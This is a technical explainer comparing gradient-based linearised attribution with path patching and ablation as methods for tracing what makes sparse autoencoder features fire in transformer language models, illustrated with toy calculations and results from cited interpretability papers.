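# Linearised attribution and causal intervention as ways to explain sparse autoencoder features

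## What makes a sparse autoencoder feature fire, and two ways to find out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations to split each activation vector into a few parts, called features, that a person can understand. A feature is a direction in activation space together with a number, its activation, which is zero on most inputs. The feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. Many features have a readable meaning. One may fire on Polish surnames, for example, and another on the quotation mark that opens a string in Python code.

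Reading the texts on which a feature fires most strongly usually suggests what it responds to, but doesn't explain how the model computes it, that is, which tokens and earlier parts of the model push its activation above zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have two broad ways to find this out. They can calculate contributions from gradients and weights, or they can intervene on the model and measure what changes.

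### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer, made of several attention heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the update at layer $l$ and token position $t$ is

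$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Both lines are additions. The running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, therefore equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Much of what follows rests on this. Any quantity that is a linear function of the stream splits exactly into one contribution per component, and the contributions add up to the total.

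Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head's QK ("query" and "key") circuit computes how much weight each token so far gets. Its OV ("output" and "value") circuit multiplies each source token's vector by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results at the destination. This output is linear in the source vectors if the attention weights are held constant, but the weights depend nonlinearly on the input.

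The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Common choices for the nonlinear function are ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. A LayerNorm precedes each sublayer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The division is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the whole vector, though an analyst can treat the divisor as a constant.

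### What an SAE computes, and why its features are hard to trace

Single neurons would be the obvious units to explain. Unfortunately many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely reason is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works tolerably well as long as few features are active at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Their SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ as

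$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the feature's encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature fires. The vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total activation, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input.

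A feature's score is the dot product of $x$ with its encoder direction, before the biases and the ReLU are applied. Researchers who trace causes mostly work with the score because it varies even when the feature does not fire, and so reflects partial causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the selection rules that more recent SAEs use in place of the ReLU. JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold. TopK keeps only the largest values on each input, so a feature can fail to fire because other features scored higher, and explaining its score then only partly explains its firing. Shi and colleagues also prefer the word "latents" for what an SAE learns, because a match with the model's own features still needs to be shown. Here, "feature" means the learned direction, without assuming that match.

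Suppose the SAE takes its input from the residual stream. Then the feature score is linear in the stream, and a few dot products tell exactly how much each earlier component contributed. For an SAE trained on MLP activations the score looks like this instead:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j\, g(u_j \cdot x_{\text{mid}} + c_j)$$

Neuron $j$ has input weights $u_j$ and bias $c_j$, $g$ is the nonlinear function, and $w_j$ is the weight that the feature puts on that neuron. (An SAE trained on the MLP's output has a score of the same form, because the second matrix only changes the $w_j$.) SAE features are typically dense combinations of neurons, not combinations of a handful that one could study one by one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that explaining how such a feature arises may therefore mean accounting for an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

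Suppose a neuron's value is $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the contributions of two attention heads and both equal 0.8. The neuron's value is then 0.6. Removing either head drops the value to zero, so there is no obviously right way to split the 0.6 between the two heads. An SAE feature may add up a thousand such neurons.

### Differentiate, or change a part and rerun

The first strategy approximates the MLP as linear at one input. A researcher takes the gradient of the feature score with respect to the stream that enters the MLP. This gradient is a direction in the residual stream, so the researcher can use it in place of the feature and take its dot product with each head's output (direct score attribution) or with every token's embedding (de-embedding). In the example, both gradients are 1, and the method assigns each head a contribution of 0.8. The calculation takes little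 compute. The approximation holds near the chosen input, but only experiments can show how far from that input it remains accurate.

The second strategy intervenes on the model directly, without approximating it. The researcher chooses a clean input, on which the feature fires, and a similar corrupted input that lacks the property thought to matter. In work on model outputs, a standard clean input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and swapping the names gives the corrupted version. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean input, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and records how the score changes. Path patching confines the change to chosen downstream components, and ablation removes a component's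 information by substituting zeros or a value from some other input.

Papers differ in what they call the two inputs and in which direction they patch. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses "original" and "patch" inputs and overwrites activations in the original run, while others restore clean activations in a corrupted run. The direction can matter a great deal for a gradient estimate. Suppose the corrupted input sets $q$ to zero in the example. Patching that zero into the clean run lowers the neuron's value by 0.6, and the gradient predicts a drop of 0.8, which is fairly close. In the corrupted run, the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so the gradient predicts that restoring $q$ will have no effect, but restoring it raises the neuron's value by 0.6.

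### Where the comparison comes from

Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared the two strategies for SAE features in a 2024 post. The work came from a two-week research sprint, and they called it very preliminary. They used two toy transformers, one with one layer and one with two, each with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 neurons per MLP. They studied five features, picked largely because they looked interesting, but reported every case they began. They thought that linearising the MLP is faster than path patching and offers some hope of an explanation that holds beyond a single input, while path patching is often sufficient and more reliable.

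A two-layer model provides limited evidence for a general claim, because a path from the input to a feature crosses at most two MLPs and the error of a linear approximation has little opportunity to accumulate. Most of the better later measurements come from larger models.

### Three yardsticks, one of them double

The methods differ in compute, faithfulness and interpretability. Compute is the simplest of these, and is measured by the number of forward or backward passes through the model a researcher needs to get an answer.

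Interpretability concerns what a person learns from the result, and above all whether it goes beyond one input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give an example. Patching on one text shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames makes a later feature fire. Would a feature for English surnames do the same on another text? Are there texts where the Polish feature fires and the later one stays silent? One patching experiment answers neither question, and neither does one gradient. (Their own remedy is the transcoder, a wide, sparse substitute that they train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.)

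"Faithfulness" is the troublesome word, because the literature uses it for at least two different things. One is *estimate accuracy*, the closeness of an attribution to the measured effect of the same intervention. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a clean definition. Let $M$ be the quantity of interest, $a$ a component's activation and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it. Then

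$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad E = \Delta - \hat\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect, $\hat\Delta$ the gradient estimate (attribution patching) and $E$ the error. In the example, $\Delta$ is −0.6, $\hat\Delta$ is −0.8 and $E$ is 0.2.

The other is *circuit faithfulness*. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To test it, a researcher keeps the circuit, overwrites everything else, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the common ratio

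$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

in which $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, $C$ the circuit, $M$ now the whole model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit restores the whole effect. Other works build the score differently: *MechRL* (2026) starts from the divergence between the next-token predictions of the circuit and those of the full model. The pass marks vary too, from 85% in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) to 0.9 in *Failure by Interference* (2025), so a reader should be slow to compare faithfulness figures across papers.

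Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use "faithfulness" for both estimate accuracy and circuit faithfulness. Their method replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from a different propagation rule. They call it more faithful because its scores track activation patching better, which is estimate accuracy. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, the correlation with activation patching is 0.956, against 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. They then compare the faithfulness of feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, where they mean circuit faithfulness.

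A method that does well on circuit-level scores may not estimate the effects of individual components accurately. Zhang and Wang tested such estimates from GIM, a gradient method designed for circuit-level scores. GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, though they note that this is no argument against GIM for its intended use. Better estimates improved the recovery of known circuits in their experiments, but they add that accuracy on single components does not by itself make a circuit complete or minimal.

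Circuit faithfulness has weaknesses of its own as a yardstick. Agreement on a single input is thin evidence, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), since a circuit may implement a very different function that happens to coincide with the model's at that point. A more worrying result comes from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which compares circuits of equal size that the same automated method had found from different random seeds. Faithfulness sometimes preferred the circuit that performed worse on held-out inputs. In one group of such misranked pairs, with zeros as the replacement values, following faithfulness cost 11.75 percentage points of held-out performance on average. (The average covers misranked pairs only, so it measures how bad the mistake is when it happens and says nothing about how often it does.)

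### What causes a feature, and what a feature causes

The later evidence also mixes the question of what makes a feature fire with the question of what the feature, once it fires, does to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues separated the two from the start. They wanted an interpretable account of when a feature is active and another of its downstream effects, and they wanted the two accounts to be consistent. The answers can look quite different. One feature in the 2024 post fires mainly on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, and the token whose probability it raises most is "django", the name of a Python web framework. A good answer to the first question also doesn't guarantee much of an answer to the second, because, as Shi and colleagues observe, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

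The same algebra applies to the causes of a feature, when $M$ in Zhang and Wang's definition is the feature's score, and to effects on the output, when $M$ is the log-probability of the next word. Zhang and Wang, like Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, mainly measure effects on the output. An edge between two features describes both a cause of the later feature and an effect of the earlier one.

It is unclear how far results about outputs carry over to the causes of features. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component. Usually only one LayerNorm and one MLP lie between an attention head and a feature in the next MLP, while dozens of each may lie between that head and the output of a deep model. This suggests that gradient estimates of a nearby feature's score are more accurate than the output results would imply. Going from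 the feature's score to its activation adds another nonlinearity, the SAE's own ReLU or TopK rule, and Zhang and Wang leave measuring its effect to future work.

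## How to attribute a feature by linearising the MLP

The linearised approach uses the identity $w \cdot Wx = (W^\top w) \cdot x$. If a layer computes $Wx$, the dot product of its output with a direction $w$ equals the dot product of its input $x$ with $W^\top w$. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) used this to carry directions backwards through a model one component at a time, starting from outputs such as the difference between the model's scores for "she" and "he" as the next word. The 2024 post on SAE features does the same, but starts from a feature's encoder direction.

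### From the feature to a direction in the residual stream

An MLP is not a matrix, but near any one input its gradient behaves like one. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, picks a token on which the feature fires, and differentiates the feature score with respect to the MLP's input $x_0$ at that token:

$$v = \nabla_x \big[\, w \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \,\big]_{x = x_0}$$

The result, $v$, is the linearised feature vector. For a score that sums over neurons, as in the formula given earlier, and leaving LayerNorm aside for now, it works out as

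$$v = \sum_j w_j \, g'(u_j \cdot x_0 + c_j)\, u_j$$

So $v$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' input weights, and the chosen example affects it only through the slopes $g'$. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, so a neuron that is off at $x_0$ contributes nothing to $v$, even if a slightly different input would turn it on. GELU slopes vary smoothly, but a neuron whose pre-activation is far below zero still contributes very little.

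### Splitting the score among heads and tokens

Now that the feature has a direction in the residual stream, the additivity of the stream does the rest. In a one-layer model, the stream that enters the MLP at token $t$ is the token's embedding $e_t$ plus the outputs of the attention heads, and each head's output is itself a sum over source tokens $s$. Hence (omitting constant bias terms)

$$v \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(t)} = v \cdot e_t + \sum_h \sum_s A^{h}_{ts}\; v \cdot \big(W_{OV}^{h}\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(s)}\big)$$

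where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that head $h$ at token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $x_{\text{pre}}^{(s)}$ is the source token's vector after the LayerNorm that precedes attention. This is direct score attribution. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of head and source token. GELU-1L, the one-layer model in the 2024 post, has eight heads, so the last token of a 20-token prompt gets 160 such terms and one more for the direct path from its own embedding.

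These terms add up to $v \cdot x_{\text{mid}}$, which usually differs from the feature score, so they aren't shares of the score. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, the two heads' terms are 0.8 each and add up to 1.6, while the neuron's value is 0.6. The neuron's bias of −1 accounts for the difference. With ReLU neurons, the biases always account for the whole difference. With GELU neurons, there is a further difference because GELU's slope at a point differs from the ratio of its output to its input.

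A different linearisation removes that remainder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) deals with models that use SiLU, a relative of GELU that multiplies a neuron's input $z$ by a gate $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. The paper holds the gate at its current value and treats the rest as linear. At $z = 1$, the gate and the neuron's output are both 0.73, but the slope of SiLU is 0.93. Multiplying the input by the frozen gate reproduces the output exactly, so a researcher who wants to account for the score might prefer this method. A researcher who wants to predict small interventions might prefer the slope, which better approximates the effect of a small change in the input.

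### The same calculation as attribution patching

What, then, does a contribution of 0.8 mean? The clearest answer comes from the technique behind the method. In 2023 Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described a gradient shortcut for activation patching, which he had worked on at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation to patch. Nanda treated the model as locally linear and estimated all the patches from one gradient, which gives the $\hat\Delta$ defined earlier. He mostly restored clean activations in a corrupted run and so took the gradient there, but the technique works in the other direction too. He also gave a version for paths, which estimates what happens when only one later component sees the change. It takes the output $o$ of the earlier component and the gradient of $M$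 with respect to the *input* of the later one:

$$(o_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_{x_{\text{late}}} M$$

If the later component is the MLP and $M$ is the feature score, the gradient in the clean run is exactly $v$. Replacing the earlier component's output $o$ with zero therefore changes the score by an estimated $(0 - o)\cdot v = -\,o \cdot v$, which is the direct score attribution with its sign reversed. So if a head contributes 0.8, the score is predicted to fall by about 0.8 if the MLP received zeros in place of that head's output and everything else stayed the same.

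Replacing the head's output with its output on a corrupted input gives $(o_{\text{corr}} - o_{\text{clean}}) \cdot v$, an estimate of resample ablation along the same path. This variant needs one more forward pass, but it cancels out whatever the two inputs have in common.

Nanda had already suggested using an internal activation, such as a single neuron's, as $M$. Dunefsky and Cohan also studied the gradient as a vector in its own right. Attribution patching only multiplies the gradient by a change in activation, but a researcher who keeps the gradient can compare it with any other vector in the residual stream, including vectors for words that do not occur in the prompt.

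### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The model's embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for each token in its vocabulary. The product

$$W_E^\top v$$

therefore gives a score to every token, 48,262 of them in GELU-1L. This is de-embedding. A token's score estimates how much it would add to the feature score if it stood at the position in question, counting only the direct path from embedding to MLP. (Changing the token would also change what the attention heads do, and the calculation leaves that out.)

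If no MLP sits between the token embeddings and the feature, de-embedding needs no approximation beyond the treatment of LayerNorm. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores tokens by comparing their embeddings with the encoder direction of an SAE that takes its input from the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues do the same with the encoder directions of transcoders. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these they inferred, without looking at any text, that the feature was for surnames, mostly Polish ones. These scores depend only on the weights, so they hold for every input. For an SAE feature behind an MLP, all 48,262 scores also depend on the slopes from a single example.

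A linear approximation may be inaccurate here because moving from one token to another is a large jump, with no real inputs in between. Nanda expected attribution patching to work "terribly" at the embeddings because he doubted that they have a continuous structure. De-embedding also relies on a linear approximation at the embeddings, so a high score is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

In an example from the 2024 post, feature 8 of the 16,384 in the GELU-1L SAE fires mainly on `('` in Python code. De-embedding ranked `('` highest, as expected, but it also scored ह highly, a letter of the script used for Hindi with no obvious connection to Python strings. The researchers suspected a bug, but when they ran the model on a prompt containing ह, the feature did activate on it, though less strongly than on `('`.

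They were not sure whether the feature responds to two unrelated things or the SAE failed to separate them. Similarity between the two tokens' embeddings probably doesn't explain the result, because other tokens have embeddings closer to that of `('` and do not trigger the feature. Nobody would have thought to try a Hindi letter after reading the top examples, but it was found with a single matrix multiplication. Running the model over a large enough corpus might also have revealed it.

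### Reading through an attention head

The direct path concerns only the token on which the feature fires. To find out which *earlier* tokens matter, the researcher pulls $v$ back through a head's value-output matrix and de-embeds again:

$$v_h = \big(W_{OV}^{h}\big)^\top v, \qquad \text{token scores} = W_E^\top v_h$$

The scores rank tokens by how much each would raise the feature score if head $h$ attended to it. They do not measure whether the head would attend to it, which depends on the QK circuit.

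The `('` feature shows why both are needed. Direct score attribution picked out heads 0 and 3. On one example, head 0 contributed through the tokens `':` and `('`, and head 3 through a token with closing brackets. The de-embedding for head 0 listed string openers such as `(['`, along with line breaks followed by spaces, and head 3's listed closers such as `})`. This fits a feature that needs a code context with lists or tuples of strings. The plain quotation mark `'` also scored highly for head 0 but contributed almost nothing on the example. The head's attention score before the softmax was 51.15 for `'` and 63.86 for `':`. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so the quotation mark got almost no weight.

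Head 3's top-scoring token was "Illustration", which had no apparent effect on the feature in the first prompts the researchers tried. They thought its high score might be an artefact of the linear approximation, but they had not examined the QK circuits for this feature and could not rule out that the token matters in other contexts.

### What fixed attention weights leave out

This attribution treats the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$ as constants. An earlier component can affect a feature through a head by changing the information the head copies or by changing which positions the head attends to. With fixed weights, the attribution includes only the first effect. Dunefsky and colleagues accept this limitation in their transcoder work because they consider what a head copies informative enough by itself.

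For some heads, a linearised account clearly leaves out an important part of the computation. In the IOI task, certain late heads copy a name to the output, and Nanda describes their work as mainly choosing where to attend. A linearised account of one of these heads would correctly show that it copied "Mary", but would attribute nothing to the earlier heads that steered it away from "John".

The 2024 post filled the gap by manually computing attention scores for pairs of tokens that the OV analysis had flagged. Another option is to differentiate through the softmax too, as ordinary attribution patching does, but the softmax is flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient misses large changes. ACC++, a more recent method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explains the attention decision itself by looking for low-dimensional signals that cause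 a head to attend from one token to another. It needs only a single forward pass.

### A feature for "is" in religious and political text

The method works especially well on feature 4958 of the same SAE. This feature fires mainly on "is", and occasionally on other forms of "to be", but apparently only in texts about theology or politics. It therefore has to combine a word with a context, and the linearised calculation separated the two quite cleanly.

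| Route to the MLP | Tokens that score highly |
|---|---|
| Direct path | "is", then other forms of "to be" |
| Head 0 | "be", "was", "is", "been" |
| Head 4 | "mythology", "soul", "urrection", "existential", "Divine" |

On actual texts, head 0 mostly attended from "is" to itself, which reinforced the direct path. Head 4 contributed through tokens such as "spirit", "Plato" and the "ism" of "fundamentalism". The researchers suggested that features of the form "this token in that context" might generally work this way, with the direct path detecting the token and a few heads gathering related words from the surrounding text.

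I would be a little more cautious about two parts of this.

The post lists only religious or philosophical tokens for head 4, none obviously political, so the political half of the label is based on the top-activating texts. A list of contributions also can't show whether the feature needs both of them. In the $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ example, the neuron requires both heads, but the attribution of 0.8 to each would look the same if either head alone were enough. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, such as running the model on "is" in a cookery text.

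### Going back through more than one layer

In a deeper model, the stream that enters the last MLP also contains the outputs of earlier MLPs. The researcher handles each of these as before, by differentiating again. If $v_1$ is the linearised feature vector at the input of the second MLP, then

$$v_0 = \nabla_x \big[\, v_1 \cdot \text{MLP}^{(0)}(x) \,\big]_{x = x_0'}$$

is its counterpart at the input of the first, where $x_0'$ is that MLP's own input on the same example. Dunefsky and Cohan state the general rule as an algorithm. Choose a path through the model and walk it backwards, multiplying by the transposed OV matrix at each head and taking a gradient at each nonlinearity. Every path yields its own vector, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The error should also grow with each MLP on the path.

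The 2024 post tested this on GELU-2L, a two-layer model, using a feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in `{'name': '`. After both MLPs were linearised, the top tokens included `=”`, `':'` and `="`. These make sense because they all introduce a value after a key, but the token on which the feature actually fires ranked 102nd.

Instead of going all the way back to the tokens, a researcher can stop at an SAE trained on the earlier MLP's output. The contribution of feature $i$ in that SAE is

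$$f_i \,(v_1 \cdot d_i)$$

where $f_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The products $v_1 \cdot d_i$, which one obtains for all features at once by multiplying $v_1$ by the transposed decoder matrix, say how strongly each earlier feature would drive the later one per unit of activation. In GELU-2L these connections turned out to be dense, which limits what a person can learn from them.

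An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so the contributions of its features do not cover everything the MLP wrote to the residual stream. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses SAEs on the word embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs of GPT-2, and writes the residual stream as the sum of all their active features plus one error term per SAE for what that SAE misses. The error terms get attributions too, and a large attribution to one suggests that the named features leave out much of the cause. *Circuit Tracing* avoids differentiating through MLPs by replacing them with a trained cross-layer transcoder, but it then explains a model that only approximates the original.

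### Where to take the gradient

Since $v$ depends on the example, the choice of example matters. A GELU neuron with an input of −2 has a slope of about −0.09, so a small increase in the input lowers the output. But raising the input to 1 increases the output from roughly −0.05 to 0.84. A gradient taken at the wrong point can therefore have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

Dunefsky and Cohan guarded against this by differentiating at a point where two competing outputs have equal scores. To study the difference between the scores for "her" and "him", they took one input with a female name, where the difference is positive, and one with a male name, where it is negative. The difference must be zero somewhere on the straight line between the two MLP inputs, so they used that point. For an SAE feature, the equivalent is the point between a firing input and a silent one where the score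 just reaches the SAE's threshold. However, such a point is artificial, because there may not be any text that produces it.

The 2024 post used an example on which the feature fires strongly. This is easier, and the neurons that support the feature tend to be on for such an example, so $v$ includes them. The approximation was also much better near such examples than near inputs where the feature is inactive. Averaging the gradient over many strong examples reduces the dependence on any one of them.

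### Freezing LayerNorm or differentiating through it

The LayerNorm in front of the MLP presents another choice. The researcher can include it in the gradient, or freeze it, which means treating the number it divides by as a constant. Leave aside the subtraction of the mean and the learned weights, both of which are linear. What remains rescales the vector to a fixed length, $x \mapsto \sqrt{d}\, x / \lVert x \rVert$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. Let $r$ be the linearised feature vector just after this step, and let $\hat{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$. The two options give

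$$v_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x \rVert}\, r, \qquad v_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x \rVert}\,\big(r - (r \cdot \hat{x})\,\hat{x}\big)$$

Differentiating removes the component of $r$ that is parallel to the residual stream, because LayerNorm discards the stream's length. Doubling the stream leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative in the stream's direction is zero.

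It follows that $v_{\text{diff}} \cdot x = 0$. So if a researcher differentiates through LayerNorm and attributes the score on the same example, the contributions of all components sum to zero, however strongly the feature fires. A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Ignoring the factor $\sqrt{d}$, let $r = (1, 0)$ and let the stream be the sum of two components, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The stream has length 5, and the score is 0.6.

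| Component | Frozen | Differentiated | Actual drop in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| $(0, 4)$ | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |

Freezing gets the first component exactly right but misses the second, which has no effect of its own and only leaves less length for the first. Differentiating accounts for that loss of length but understates the first component. Neither option is correct in general, which may be why freezing worked better for some features and differentiating for others in the 2024 post's tests.

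Including LayerNorm might make little difference in a large model. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so $r$ should have only a small component parallel to the stream. Dunefsky and Cohan prove that, for a random $r$, the expected angle between $r$ and the gradient is below $2\arccos\sqrt{1 - 1/(d-1)}$, or about five degrees for a stream of width $d = 512$. For three vectors they derived from real tasks, the cosine similarity between the versions with and without LayerNorm was at least 0.998.

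But a feature fires because the stream has a substantial component along its direction, so that direction is not random with respect to the input. In a toy model, one token's representation can also make up a large part of the stream. The 2024 post found much larger discrepancies, which it tentatively attributes to these effects, and recommends freezing LayerNorm where possible.

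## How to test a feature's causes by path patching and ablation

Intervening on the model avoids having to choose between freezing LayerNorm and differentiating through it. The researcher changes the vector that enters the LayerNorm, runs the real LayerNorm and MLP on it, and measures the effect on the feature score. The result is exact for that change, but how much the researcher can infer about the feature's causes depends on what they changed and what they changed it to.

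### Patching one path into a feature

If direct score attribution suggests that an attention head helps activate an MLP feature in the same layer, the path to test is the one from the head to the MLP.

1. Run the model on a clean input and pick a token on which the feature fires. Store the stream $x_{\text{mid}}$ at that token, the head's output $o_{\text{clean}}$ and the feature score.
2. Choose a replacement $o_{\text{new}}$. Usually this is the head's output at the same position on a corrupted input.
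3. Build the input that the MLP would have received if the head had written $o_{\text{new}}$ and nothing else had changed: $x' = x_{\text{mid}} - o_{\text{clean}} + o_{\text{new}}$.
4. Apply the LayerNorm, the MLP and the feature's encoder direction to $x'$, and subtract the clean score.
5. Repeat this over many pairs of inputs. Look at the individual results as well as the mean, because a head that raises the score on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half has a mean effect near zero.

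Any gap between the measured change and the linear estimate, $(o_{\text{new}} - o_{\text{clean}}) \cdot v$ with $v$ the linearised feature vector, is approximation error.

The sender can also be an earlier SAE feature, but then the replacement needs some care. An SAE's reconstruction differs from the true activation, so swapping in an edited reconstruction changes two things at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that keeps the reconstruction error in place. For a single feature $i$, it is

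$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

where $h$ is the true activation, $f_i'$ the feature's new activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction.

### When other components lie in between

If the head is several layers below the feature, overwriting its output everywhere also changes the heads and MLPs in between, so the measured effect combines the head's direct effect on the feature with its indirect effects through those components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to separate these effects. The study used the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its corrupted inputs replaced the original names with three unrelated random names, which kept the grammar but left no right answer. Every name was a single token, so token positions matched between the original and corrupted sentences.

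Wang and colleagues' path patching method takes four forward passes. The first two record the activations on the clean and corrupted inputs. In the third, the model runs on the clean input with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. All other heads stay fixed at their clean outputs, while the model recomputes the MLPs and LayerNorms. The researcher saves the value that the chosen receiver gets in this pass. In the fourth, the model runs on the clean input with only the receiver changed to that saved value, and the researcher measures the output. They averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

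If the receiver is the MLP just before the feature, the researcher can read the feature score in the third pass and skip the fourth. The fourth pass is for receivers earlier in the model, such as the query of a head that feeds the feature. Patching a query tests whether an earlier component changes where the head attends, which attribution with fixed attention weights leaves out. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues patched earlier heads into only the queries of the heads that copy the right name. Four of the earlier heads had a significant effect, and patching those four together moved attention towards the first mention of the wrong name.

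Their definition of a direct path includes routes through intermediate MLPs. Only a stricter definition, which also holds those MLPs fixed, matches the dot product with $v$. The two definitions coincide when no MLP lies between sender and receiver. In a deeper model, a researcher comparing path patching with attribution should check that both include the same routes, or the comparison will show a disagreement unrelated to linearisation.

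### What to put in the component's place

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, as Wang and colleagues point out, although direct score attribution implicitly assumes it. Later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a sort of bias. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every text and the MLP has adapted to it, zeroing the head may change thousands of feature scores, even though the head carries almost no information about the text. Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

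Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This keeps whatever those inputs have in common and removes what varies between them, so the choice of inputs determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model uses to do the task. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

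Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The reasoning comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations of a network's behaviour. The claim that a model does not use an activation usually means that the activation carries no information relevant to the behaviour. The model may still need the activation to have a normal value, so replacing it with a huge number or an invalid value could change the behaviour even when the claim is true. A value from a randomly chosen input has the usual properties of that component's activations but is unrelated to the current input.

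| Replacement | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including any constant part | What would the score be if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference inputs | Does it matter how this input differs from the average? |
| Value from a random input | The connection to this particular input | Does the component carry information about this input that the feature uses? |
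| Value from a matched input | The property in which the two inputs differ | Does the feature depend on that property through this component? |

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) show how much the answers can differ. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. They changed what individual heads contributed, either by adding random noise to the input or by using a prompt with a different number.

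| Head | Probability of a number, with noise | Probability of a number, with another number's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |

They suspect that these heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Replacing activations with noise destroys that information, but replacing them with activations from a prompt with another number preserves it, because every prompt in the set contains a number. So the heads may affect whether the continuation is a number but not which number it is, and each type of replacement reveals only one of these facts.

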